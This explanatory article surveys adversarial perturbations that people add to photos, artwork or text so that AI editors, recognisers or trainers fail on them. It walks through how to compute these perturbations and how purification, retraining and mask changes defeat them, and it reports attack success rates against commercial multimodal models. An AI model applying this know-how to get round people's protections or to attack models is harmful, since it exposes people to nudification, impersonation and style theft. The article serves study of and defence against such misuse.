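# Protective adversarial perturbations against unauthorised use of AI models

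## What a protective perturbation is

A protective perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image, a text or another input that causes an AI model to refuse or fail when someone uses that input in a way its protector does not allow. An illustrator can add one to a portfolio before posting it online, so that a model trained on the pictures learns the wrong style. A parent can add one to a family photo, so that an AI image editor produces a useless result. People who look at the altered picture should notice little or nothing. The *protector* is whoever adds the perturbation, usually the owner of the content and sometimes the owner of a model. The *unauthorised user* is whoever uses the protected input or model in a way the protector has not allowed.

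The technique exploits a weakness of neural networks that researchers first studied as a security problem.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel as numbers and calculates a score for each label it can give. Anyone who has the classifier's weights, the numbers set by training, can also calculate the *gradient*, which shows how much a score would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the weights, whereas making an adversarial example means keeping the weights fixed and changing each pixel value slightly in the direction that does the most damage to the output.

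*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The classifier VGG-19 correctly labelled a photo of a robin with 98.23% confidence. When the researchers changed each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, VGG-19 mislabelled the photo, although a person cannot tell the two versions apart.

The direction of the change matters much more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested this on handwritten digits. When random noise made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none correctly when the perturbations were computed for that specific network, although they were only about a sixteenth as strong as the noise.

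Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced this to simple arithmetic. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and every value moves by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by about 24, though each value contributes very little. With random noise of the same strength, the changes raise the sum about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel. In their best-known demonstration, a single step along the gradient, one brightness level in size, changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photo.

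*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current models that answer questions about images are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even those computed using only the component that first processes the image.

### Reversing the roles

Security researchers treat whoever adds a perturbation as the adversary and the model's failure as the harm, but someone who adds a protective perturbation wants the model to fail. Some papers still use the older terms, which can confuse newcomers. For example, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) calls the person who shields her own face the "attacker" and the company that scrapes her photos the "defender".

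Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protections for visual content, give one general condition for all of them except provenance marks, which serve to prove where an image came from or how someone used it, not to make a model fail. The protector releases x̃ = T(x) such that

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε  and  F(g(x̃)) ≠ y.

Suppose a woman wants to post a portrait of herself and does not want strangers to edit it. The symbols then have these meanings:

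| Symbol | In the case of the portrait |
|---|---|
| x | the original photo |
| T | the program she runs on the photo before posting; x̃ is the version she posts |
| d | a measure of how far the posted version differs from the original |
| ε | the budget, the largest difference she accepts |
| g | whatever happens to the file afterwards: the website compresses it, a stranger crops it or tries to clean it |
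| F | the unwanted pipeline, here the image editor that the stranger runs |
| y | the result the stranger wants, here a convincing picture of her in a scene that never took place |

The first half of the condition keeps the photo worth posting. The second half protects it, but only for the range of F and g for which it holds. A perturbation that defeats one editor on an unaltered file satisfies the condition for one F and for a g that does nothing. The woman controls neither F nor g once the photo is online.

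F can be a finished model that someone runs on the photo, or it can include training. Researchers use the term *image immunisation* when the aim is to stop an existing editing model from carrying out an edit. An *unlearnable example* is a training item perturbed so that a model trained on it learns little of use. Much unauthorised training is *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, such as twenty pictures by one artist. When F includes training, the failure appears later and on other images, for instance when a face recogniser trained on a woman's protected portraits fails to identify her in an unaltered street-camera picture.

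The inequality requires the unauthorised use to fail completely. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) sets a lower goal. A determined forger can always use Photoshop instead, so the paper aims to remove the ease that AI has brought to editing.

### The budget

An ordinary digital photo stores each colour value of a pixel in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, and a budget of 16/255 by at most 16, about 6%. The limit applies to each value separately, so every value in the picture can change by the maximum at once.

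Salman and colleagues chose 16/255 as large enough to disrupt an editor and small enough to go unnoticed. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) used 8/255 on photos of faces and notes that a protector can lower the figure to keep the pictures more faithful. Smaller perturbations are harder to see but usually protect less well. Some tools measure d differently. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) limited a score for visible structural difference, which cannot be compared directly with a budget in brightness levels.

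### Computing the perturbation

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The protector first chooses a *loss*, a single number that falls as the model's output comes closer to the failure she wants. A program calculates the gradient of the loss for every pixel value and moves each value one small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a step takes a value beyond the budget, the program moves it back to the edge of the permitted range, a correction called "projection". It then repeats the process on the altered picture. Salman and colleagues ran 200 rounds with steps of 2/255. Eight steps in one direction take a value to the limit of 16/255, so the remaining rounds mostly rearrange the pattern within the budget.

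In a *targeted* attack, the protector steers the model's output towards something she has chosen, such as a plain grey image or another person's face. In an *untargeted* attack, she only pushes the output away from the correct result.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how dependable PGD is in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better. The tests used small classifiers of digits and thumbnail pictures. Still, for a protector who has the weights of the right model, finding a perturbation that works as long as nobody alters the protected file is usually the easy part.

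For image generators and editors, the choice of loss depends on how the model is built. Many of them, including the openly available Stable Diffusion, are *latent diffusion models*, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced to save computing power. Such a model has three parts:

- An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent representation. With a reduction factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.
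- A denoiser, which has learned to predict the noise in a noisy latent representation, removes noise step by step while a text prompt guides the result. To edit a photo, the model adds noise to that photo's latent representation and starts from there.
- A decoder turns the finished representation back into pixels.

Everything the editor uses from the photo passes through the encoder. If a perturbation changes the encoder's output enough, the denoiser starts from a wrong representation of the photo. A protector can also target the denoiser directly, but this takes more computation because it requires backpropagating through repeated denoising steps.

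### Surrogate models and transfer

All of this assumes that the protector has *white-box* access to the model she wants to defeat, meaning that she has its weights and can calculate gradients on it. With *black-box* access, she can only send inputs and look at outputs. *Grey-box* access is in between, where she knows some part of the system, such as a public encoder that it shares with other models. The *target model* is the one that the unauthorised user runs. When the protector doesn't have its weights, she computes the perturbation on a *surrogate model* that she does have and hopes for *transfer*, meaning that the perturbation also works on the target.

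A perturbation made for one model can also fool others, but its success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues took perturbations that always fooled the network they were made for and tried them on other digit classifiers. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair of networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a similar range for the field, from a few percent to almost 100%, and recommends computing the perturbation on several surrogates together. If the target answers queries, one can also train a surrogate to imitate it, as *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes.

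Recent commercial models show the same spread. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that M-Attack-v2, an existing targeted method, succeeded on 39.5% of images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and on 5.5% with the later GPT-5.4. Between Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and 4.7, the rate rose slightly, from 21.5% to 23.5%. A success rate measured on one model therefore predicts little about its successor, which is not always harder to attack.

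Zhang and colleagues point out that access levels have opposite implications for protectors and security researchers. In security research, white-box access is the informative test because a defence that survives it has survived the worst case. A protector can rarely inspect the service that will process her photo, so a white-box success shows only that the perturbation works under the most favourable conditions. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that no existing immunisation method was effective against closed commercial image editors.

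### Purification

Even the model that the protector targeted may receive an altered version of the released file. *Purification* is any processing that removes a perturbation before the input reaches the model. It is one of the possible operations g in the general condition. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no special skill. The user adds a little random noise to the protected picture, which disturbs the perturbation's exact pattern, and then runs an upscaler, a model trained to turn small, noisy pictures into clean, larger ones. The upscaler removes much of the perturbation along with the added noise. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) reaches the same result with general-purpose image generators.

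Some processing happens without hostile intent, as when a website compresses every upload. An *adaptive test* is more demanding, because the tester acts as an unauthorised user who knows about the protection and tries to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues observe that claims of protection fail most often under adaptive tests.

### Origins

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in December 2013, and protective uses followed within a few years. Some were worn, such as printed glasses that made a face recogniser misidentify the wearer. Others altered the image itself. Zhang and colleagues list a 2017 method that perturbs the images in a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website sets to keep out bots, and a 2018 method that perturbs photos before upload. The glasses and the 2018 method both worked against a recogniser that was already trained, and both required white-box access to it. In 2020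 the Fawkes tool targeted training instead. Users "cloaked" their pictures before posting them, so that a recogniser trained on those pictures would fail to identify them in later, unaltered ones. Image generators brought a new kind of misuse, and two defences against it appeared in February 2023. Salman and colleagues introduced image immunisation with PhotoGuard, and *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) applied cloaking to artistic style. By August 2026 Zhang and colleagues had counted five research communities that had begun using adversarial perturbations for protection, largely independently and with different vocabularies and measures of success.

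### Why the protector must act first

An attacker who uses adversarial examples usually has the advantage of moving second, because the model's operator commits to a defence that the attacker can study and adapt to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that publishing a protected photo reverses this order. The protector commits when the photo is released, since nobody can change the perturbation in a copy that someone has already downloaded. The unauthorised user can then keep trying different models and ways of processing the photo.

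"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes the contest over face recognition as a game in rounds. In each round, people upload newly perturbed photos, and the company that scrapes them may train on everything it has collected so far. If the company later finds a training method that resists the perturbations of earlier rounds, it can apply that method to the old photos and ignore all newer ones. The old photos are enough because faces change slowly, so a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30. A single success at any time therefore undoes the protection, and better perturbations on later uploads do not restore it. The company can succeed without even knowing that the photos are perturbed, by waiting until someone publishes a better recognition model and training that on its archive.

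An unauthorised user can also learn more than the protector. A protection tool for the general public has to be publicly available, so an unauthorised user can run it on other pictures and collect as many pairs of original and protected versions as a countermeasure requires. The protector usually has no access to the unauthorised user's model and may never learn whether the perturbation worked.

Artists are in the same position. After Hönig and colleagues told the makers of Glaze how they had bypassed it, the makers released a version that resists those methods, but the update cannot protect pictures that a forger has already saved. This matters more the longer a picture remains worth misusing. A news photo may need protection from editing for a few weeks, whereas a face or a painting style stays worth copying for decades.

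Salman and colleagues propose changing the order of moves by involving the companies that develop the models. A developer would offer a tool that immunises photos and commit in advance to training each later model to fail on the same perturbations, so that old protections keep working. The arrangement binds only the developers who join it, so an unauthorised user can still choose a model from one who has not.

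## Choosing which misuse and which users to protect against

Nobody can satisfy the general condition for every pipeline F and every kind of processing g, so a protector has to decide which use should fail and which people to stop before computing anything. Security researchers describe these choices in a *threat model*, which states what the unauthorised user wants, has and can do, and what the protector has. Many published protections have a threat model that nobody chose deliberately, because it follows from the pictures and prompts that the researchers used for testing. These can differ greatly from the ones involved in the misuse that worries the people in the photos.

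### The use that should fail

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid et al., 2026) documents such a mismatch for nudification, the use of AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude picture without their consent. Many abusers use *inpainting*, in which an editor fills a marked region of the photo, called the mask, with new content from a text prompt. They mask the body and keep the face. Researchers who developed protections against inpainting had mostly tested the opposite edit, which keeps the person and replaces the surroundings, with prompts such as "a man in a hospital".

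Qiwei and colleagues tried four of these protections on 648 synthetic pictures of clothed adults. They scored the outputs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less nudity. When the mask covered exactly the body, unprotected pictures scored 0.489. Two of the protections, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard, did worse than no protection, at 0.328 and 0.420. AdvPaint reached 0.951, but only because the researchers had computed its perturbation for the same mask that the abuser then used. Inpainting software commonly enlarges the mask and blurs its edge. Enlarging the mask by 7 pixels lowered AdvPaint's score to 0.739, still far better than the 0.146 for unprotected pictures with the same mask. At 31 pixels, AdvPaint scored 0.283 and most of the benefit was gone.

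Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Copying As Defense* that "protecting an image" is not a single objective, since a perturbation that works against one manipulation may do little against another. This also holds for uses that don't generate images. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that answers questions about images can infer a place or an activity even when face recognition fails. A parent who wants to hide which school a child attends therefore needs a different perturbation from one who wants to hide the child's name.

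### The target model and the processing before it

The protector also has to know whether the target model is finished or will be trained on her material. If it will be trained on her material, she cannot control how, and small differences in the training setup can affect the protection. When Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Glaze-protected art with a standard public script instead of the one Glaze's makers had used, the protection became much weaker, even before they tried to bypass it.

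A protector could in principle work out a closed service's gradient by querying it, but *MIRAGE* estimates that this takes thousands of calls and more than 50 dollars per image, so in practice she relies on transfer. *DiE-VL* (2026) deals with a grey-box case, in which several editors use the same public vision-language model to process the photo and the user's instruction, and the protector has only that model's weights. The one file she releases has to work in every such editor and with instructions she has not seen.

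She also needs to list what may happen to the file before it reaches the model. Websites compress and resize photos, and face recognition software crops and aligns faces. The list should include any other input the user gives the model, such as the mask in inpainting. Qiwei and colleagues point out that robustness tests usually alter the picture but leave the mask unchanged.

### What counts as success

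A refusal is the easiest outcome to recognise because the editor returns no picture, but this also means the user knows immediately to try something else.

Visible damage is harder to judge. Researchers often make the same edit to the protected and unprotected versions of a photo, compare the results pixel by pixel, and count a large difference as success. Qiwei and colleagues found that such a measure had almost no correlation with their nudity score (r = −0.16). Two nude pictures of the same woman can differ in pose, colour and background, and both harm her.

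A protection can also aim to make the output show the wrong person, which is enough against impersonation but not against every misuse. In the nudification tests, PhotoGuard cut a face-matching score from 0.602 to 0.104, but the pictures remained at least as sexualised as before. Qiwei and colleagues therefore require that the output neither harm the person shown nor be useful to the abuser. Abdel Magid and colleagues found a related weakness in protections that only make an editor draw less on the photo, since the editor can still produce the requested scene. They gave the editor Flux Kontext a plain black image and blocked the internal connections through which it uses that image, and it still generated a picture that followed the text instruction.

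Salman and colleagues set the most modest goal, which is to increase the effort or money that misuse takes. Zhang and colleagues recommend this goal as an honest measure wherever a capable user could remove the perturbation, and it requires the protector to say how much time, money or skill the user needs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) reports this for a protection built into a model. Retraining removed the protection in one pass without their method, but had not removed it after twenty passes when the method was used. They describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

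### Five threat models

The table applies these questions to the uses that protectors most often want to stop.

| Use to stop | What the protector has | What the unauthorised user has | What the perturbation must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a photo with a finished model | The original photo; the editor's weights or a surrogate | The protected photo; a free choice of editor, prompt and mask | Compression, resizing, purification, unseen prompts and masks, a different editor |
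| Fine-tuning on collected images | Her own pictures before she posts them; a surrogate | The whole collection, perhaps with some clean pictures; full control of the training | Compression, purification, unknown training scripts, added clean pictures, later models |
| Recognising a person or asking questions about a photo | The photos she posts herself, but not those that other people take | A face recogniser or a model that answers questions about images; often other photos of her | Compression, face cropping, purification, reworded questions, later models |
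| Having a language model or agent read a text | The text or web page before publication | A copy of the text; a free choice of model and instructions | Copying as plain text, reformatting, paraphrase, translation, other instructions |
| Using a model against its owner's restrictions | The model's weights, exclusively until release | The released weights, or only the answers of a hosted service | Further training and other changes to the weights; for a hosted service, repeated queries |

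In the last row, the protector owns the model. Kang and colleagues study a company that trains its image model to fail on photos carrying a known perturbation and then publishes the weights. The user can retrain the model and also has the public protection tool. Kang and colleagues assume the user cannot obtain an unprotected version of the parts the company changed, since swapping those back in would restore the original model without any training. This method therefore offers little protection for a model whose original version is already public.

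### Grading users by effort

The easiest user to stop is someone who gives the model the file exactly as posted. There is some evidence that such users are common. For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts from the turn of the year that asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, for an image. Replies to other people's posts made up 95% of the mentions of Grok, and 53% of 20,000 generated images showed people in minimal clothing. Someone who requests an edit in a reply never needs to download the photo, so only X's processing can change the file before it reaches the model. The 95% figure includes harmless requests, so it is only a rough guide to how abusers behave.

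Even a casual user can switch tools. An update to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of such images on X had fallen below 10% by mid-January, while Grok's own app and website remained more permissive.

Users who crop, resize or compress the picture, often without knowing that it carries a perturbation, are slightly harder to stop. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) stress in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that these users need not be malicious. They may be using an editing app that prepares photos in its own way or runs a different model from the protector's surrogate. MIRAGE calls users limited to such classical image processing "weak" and those who can also run open models "strong".

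More determined users first purify the picture with another model. Zhao and colleagues built a purifier, EditorClean, by fine-tuning an openly available image model for about four hours on one graphics card. The training needed neither protected images nor knowledge of the protection method, and EditorClean cleans a picture in about a minute. The cleaned copy works in any editor, including the protector's surrogate, and can be shared, so one person willing to purify a photo can supply many who would not have bothered.

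The hardest user to stop is one who knows the protection scheme and trains a model to defeat it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on public photos of celebrities and trained a face recogniser to treat the original and perturbed versions alike. A standard recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of the test photos of people who used these tools, while the retrained one failed on them no more often than on photos of other people.

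A user's own skill is a poor guide to the right grade, because software can do the technical work for them. Someone who pays for a nudification app uploads the file unchanged, but the app may enlarge the mask, compress the photo or purify it. A protector should therefore grade the tools that likely users can get. A teenager worried about classmates has to consider popular apps, whereas someone who wants to stay out of a face search engine has to consider a company with engineers and years to work on the problem.

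### Reading a paper's claim

Zhang and colleagues compare protections on three scales.

| Scale | Least demanding evidence | Intermediate | Most demanding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transferability*: how much access the protector needs to the target | White-box: the target's own weights | Grey-box: a component or model family shared with the target | Black-box: surrogates only |
| *Adaptability*: what processing the researchers tested | Static: none, with a fixed pipeline | Routine: compression, resizing and similar steps | Adaptive: countermeasures aimed at the protection |
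| *Deployment readiness*: where the evidence comes from | Laboratory: the researchers' own models | External: human participants or systems that the researchers do not control | Operational: sustained real use |

PhotoGuard's original evaluation was white-box, static and laboratory-based. It shows only how well the protection works against someone who runs one known editor on an unaltered file. A paper can rank high on one scale and low on another, so a reader has to check all three.

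Some common tests are easy to misclassify. Researchers who try a second editor are testing transferability, even if they call the result robustness. Varying only the prompt, the mask or the random seed tests neither another model nor a countermeasure. The strength of transferability evidence also depends on how closely the second model is related to the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues computed six protections on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that they disrupted edits by version 2.0 almost as strongly as edits by version 1.5. Because both models belong to the same family, this grey-box result is little evidence of how the protections would perform against an unrelated commercial editor.

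The label "adaptive" is the easiest to misread. It means that the researchers tried an informed countermeasure, whether or not the protection withstood it. In the survey, 18 of 34 protections against generative editing and personalisation have this label. One is Targeted Ensemble Defense, which purification weakened in its own experiments. DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint also have the label, but EditorClean removed most of the effect of both. Zhao and colleagues compared edits of protected photos with edits of the clean originals using FID, a measure of the difference between two sets of pictures, where lower scores mean they are more alike. EditorClean reduced the FID from 78.75 to 21.07 for AdvPaint and from 53.47 to 19.89 for DiffusionGuard. Compressing an unprotected photo before editing already gives an FID of 14.38.

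How much a purification experiment shows depends on how good the purifier is. Hönig and colleagues found that the makers of Mist, another style protection, had tested it against an outdated, low-resolution purification model, and that a newer model worked much better. Glaze's makers had also tested an upscaler, but they had compressed the pictures first, and the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts. The upscaler works far better on pictures with added noise.

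An unauthorised user can also try several purifiers and keep the best result, and an average over purifiers doesn't account for this. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each picture by the purifier that helped the user most. On this stricter measure, its method kept up to 93% of its effect, compared with 48% for the best earlier method, though this covers only the purifiers tested. A careful reader checks which purifier was used, how old it is, whether anyone tuned it to the protection, and how much protection remained afterwards.

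The "External" grade needs a similar check. It can mean a test on a commercial service, but the survey also gives it to a method whose outside evidence was ratings by ten volunteers. Such ratings can show whether people find the pictures acceptable, but not whether the perturbation works in a product.

### What no perturbation covers

A perturbation changes only the copies the protector adds it to. In the face recognition experiments of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a single unprotected photo among otherwise perturbed ones was enough to break the protection. Few adults can be sure no such photo exists, since friends, employers and newspapers post photos of them too. A company can also use only photos posted before the first protection tools appeared. To use newer photos, it can train a detector on the output of the public tools and discard the photos it flags. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built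 such a detector, with 99.8% precision and recall.

Unprotected copies matter less when the aim is to stop edits of a particular new photo, provided that the protector processes it before anyone else receives it. But an abuser who only wants some picture of the same person can still use an older, unprotected one. An artist with years of unprotected work online is worse off than the artists in the tests by Hönig and colleagues, which assumed that the forger had only protected pictures.

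Perturbations also do not hinder misuse done without AI models. A person can still retouch a photo in ordinary software, paint in another artist's style, recognise a neighbour, or read a protected text and retype its content.

A perturbation also cannot affect a model that never processes the protected file. A generator that learned a celebrity's face or a painter's style from clean pictures can reproduce it from a text prompt alone. A face-swapping program can take the face from any other photo of the person and put it on a stranger's body. If someone fine-tuned a model on an artist's portfolio last year, protecting her pictures now will not stop that model from working.

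## Making an open-weight image editor fail

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight editor, so the protector can have white-box access to the model that the unauthorised user is likely to run. Most research on image immunisation deals with this case, usually with a version of Stable Diffusion. *MIRAGE* shows that existing immunisation methods fail on closed commercial editors.

### PhotoGuard's two attacks

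PhotoGuard gives the protector two ways to disrupt a latent diffusion model. The simpler one, the *encoder attack*, aims only at the part that compresses the photo into a latent representation. The protector chooses a target picture t, for example a plain grey one. Projected gradient descent then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖², with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

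E is the encoder, x is the original photo and ε is the budget. The double bars mean squaring the differences between the two representations and adding them up. If the search succeeds, the altered photo still looks like the original to people, but the encoder's output for it resembles its output for the grey picture. Neither the prompt nor the denoiser appears in the formula, so the protector doesn't have to guess which edit someone will request.

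For example, suppose a picture has only two pixels, a = 100 and b = 120, and the encoder produces a single number, E = 3a − 2b, which is 60. The target is 128, the value of E for a grey picture with both pixels at 128. The budget is 8 brightness levels, and each step changes each pixel by 2. Raising a by one level raises E by 3, and raising b by one lowers E by 2, so the program raises a and lowers b to bring E closer to 128.

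| Step | a | b | E | (E − 128)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 120 | 60 | 4,624 |
| 1 | 102 | 118 | 70 | 3,364 |
| 2 | 104 | 116 | 80 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 106 | 114 | 90 | 1,444 |
| 4 | 108 | 112 | 100 | 784 |

A fifth step would give (110, 110), and the projection would return the pixels to (108, 112). The encoder's output has moved 40 of the 68 units towards grey, although neither pixel changed by more than 8. Brightening both pixels by 8 would have moved E only to 68, because their effects on E mostly cancel.

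A real encoder is not a weighted sum, so the program has to recalculate the gradient at every step. The program also has far more numbers to adjust, because it can change every colour value in the photo.

The encoder attack leaves the text prompt in force. When Salman and colleagues protected a photo of two men in this way and requested "two men in a wedding", the editor still produced two men in wedding suits, though with visible artefacts. PhotoGuard's second method, the *diffusion attack*, therefore covers the whole editor f, including the denoising steps in which the prompt takes effect:

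minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖², with the same limit on δ.

Here t is the picture that the editor should produce instead of the requested edit. In the wedding example, the suits disappeared entirely.

The diffusion attack needs a lot of memory because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every denoising step to calculate the gradient. This exceeded the 40 GB of the largest graphics card that Salman and colleagues used, so they calculated gradients through only a few steps, although the edits in their tests ran for 100. Protecting a picture without a graphics card is also slow. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured about 5 minutes per picture for the encoder attack on an ordinary processor and 45 minutes for the diffusion attack.

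To measure the damage, Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photos with the same edits of the originals. They used several scores, including SSIM, which rates how similar two pictures are in structure and equals 1 if they are identical. The average SSIM was 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75, even though those edits looked almost the same as the edits of unprotected photos. An SSIM well below 1 therefore does not prove protection and needs to be compared with the random-noise figure.

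The researchers first searched for a random seed (the number that fixes the editor's random choices) that produced a realistic edit of the original photo, then reused it on the protected version. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real user who gets a bad picture can try again with other seeds. The experiment does not measure how often at least one of twenty attempts would succeed.

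Many later methods vary these two objectives. *DCT-Shield* (2025), which mainly addresses JPEG compression, sorts earlier methods into encoder attacks, diffusion attacks and combinations of the two. AdvDM, for example, is a diffusion attack that makes the denoiser's noise predictions as wrong as possible, and Mist combines this with an encoder attack.

### Unknown masks

An inpainting editor discards the original pixels in the region it fills, including any perturbation there. Only the perturbation in the kept region remains, and it has to spoil content that the editor generates elsewhere. *Structure Disruption* (2025) argues that this fundamentally changes the threat model. The protector also does not know which region the user will fill.

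Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, found a weak point in how inpainting models work. An ordinary diffusion model starts with coarse outlines and adds fine detail late. Inpainting models produce details such as facial features in the very first denoising step, probably because their training rewards copying the kept region. DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only that step:

maximise ‖n(x + δ, M)‖², with the same limit on δ,

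where n is the noise that the denoiser predicts at the first step and M marks the region to keep. The editor subtracts predicted noise, so an exaggerated prediction throws the picture off just when the face takes shape. Each round of optimisation needs only one pass through the denoiser.

DiffusionGuard also changes the mask in every round to prepare for unknown boundaries. It traces the outline of the sensitive region, moves its points inwards by random, smoothed distances, and fills the new shape. The perturbation has to work for all these variants.

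The test used 42 pictures, mostly portraits of celebrities, with five masks and ten prompts each. Choi and colleagues computed the perturbation for each picture with one mask, and the other four imitated what users draw with a brush or a simple shape. They scored the edits with CLIP, a model that rates how well pictures and texts match. One of their scores measures how well the change in the picture matches the change the prompt requests. With the known mask, PhotoGuard lowered this score by 3.23 points, from 24.40, and DiffusionGuard lowered it by 5.45. With the unknown masks, the reductions were 0.99 and 2.45. DiffusionGuard was more effective in both cases, but both methods lost more than half of their effect when the mask changed.

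It also reached about the same level of disruption in 11 seconds as PhotoGuard did in 90, and a perturbation budget of 6/255 achieved roughly what PhotoGuard achieved with 16/255.

DiffusionGuard assumes that the protector and the user regard the same region of the image as sensitive, typically a face, and that the user wants to keep it. This fits a forger who moves a politician into a prison cell. In nudification, however, the abuser replaces the body, and Qiwei and colleagues found that DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection in this case.

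Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AdvPaint*, cover both directions: replacing an object and replacing its surroundings. Their method targets *attention*, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different places. For every position in the latent representation, an attention layer calculates a list of numbers called the query, q. It compares q with the keys, k, of all possible sources of information, and the better the match, the more of that source's value, v, it mixes into the position:

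output = softmax(q·kᵀ / √d) · v.

The softmax function turns the match scores into shares that add up to 1, and d is the number of entries in the query. In *self-attention*, keys and values come from other positions in the picture, which lets the editor fit new content to the existing content. In *cross-attention*, they come from the words of the prompt.

AdvPaint maximises the squared difference between the original and protected photos in the self-attention queries, keys and values, summed over all layers. In cross-attention it targets only the queries, because the keys and values depend on a prompt that the protector does not control. It computes one perturbation for a box around the object, enlarged by 20%, and another for everything outside the box. If a user replaces one of these regions, the other still carries a perturbation optimised to work alone.

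When Jeon and colleagues prompted the editor to replace an object with a pineapple, it didn't draw one in that region. When they kept a bear and prompted for new surroundings, it ignored the bear and drew a second one.

AdvPaint measures disruption by the FID between the edits and the input photos, so higher scores mean stronger protection. With masks that followed the object's outline, its perturbations scored 347.88 for replaced objects, compared with 230.49 for PhotoGuard's. For replaced backgrounds, the scores were 219.07 and 118.85. Most of the gain comes from AdvPaint's new objective rather than from its use of an inpainting model as the surrogate, since the older encoder objective reached only 211.35 for replaced objects when run on that same model.

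Jeon and colleagues also shifted masks at random so that they crossed the edge of the box, and found no loss of protection. Qiwei and colleagues found that protection was weaker against enlarged masks. The two results are compatible because a shifted mask uncovers about as much on one side as it covers on the other, whereas an enlarged mask only removes perturbed pixels. Enlargement is the more relevant test for anyone protecting an image, because inpainting software commonly enlarges masks.

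Later work continues in both directions. Structure Disruption focuses on the self-attention queries. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) generates varied masks in every round and computes its loss from several levels of the denoiser.

### Editors that invert the photo

Simpler editors add random noise to the photo's latent representation, which can destroy much of the original composition. Another family of editors uses *inversion*, which runs the denoising process backwards to calculate the noise from which the model would regenerate the photo. The editor then denoises from there with a changed prompt, so that a rabbit sitting in a pile of eggs can become a cat in the same pile.

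Hong, Son and colleagues, in *DIA*, found that older protections have little effect on such editors. PhotoGuard disturbs the starting point of the chain, and AdvDM disturbs predictions at randomly chosen single steps. Over many steps, the model can steer back towards the original picture. DIA attacks the chain as a whole. Its variant DIA-R solves

maximise ‖R(I(x + δ)) − (x + δ)‖², with the same limit on δ,

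where I inverts the photo into noise and R regenerates a photo from that noise. For an unprotected picture the difference is small, which is why inversion is useful for editing. The second variant, DIA-PT, looks only at the way into the noise and maximises the distance between the photo's latent representation and the result of the inversion. Both variants calculate the gradient one denoising step at a time, without storing the whole chain, and so avoid the memory problem of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack.

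Hong and colleagues tested nine combinations of inversion and editing methods on 700 pictures, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. They again used CLIP to measure how well the edits matched the prompt. In one combination, unprotected photos scored 25.46, while PhotoGuard lowered the score to 21.69 and DIA-R lowered it to 15.06. In two of the nine combinations, none of the protections lowered the score noticeably, and most raised it slightly. Hong and colleagues explain that these two editors change the picture so aggressively that they preserve little of the original anyway.

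A user who knows nothing about the protection can also weaken it by raising the number of denoising steps. Every tested method became less effective as the number rose from 20 to 1,000, because smaller steps give the model more opportunities to repair the damage. DIA kept more of its effect than the others.

### Lowering the cost per picture

All the methods described so far run a new optimisation for every photo. That is acceptable for someone with ten portraits, but not for a photo agency or a social network.

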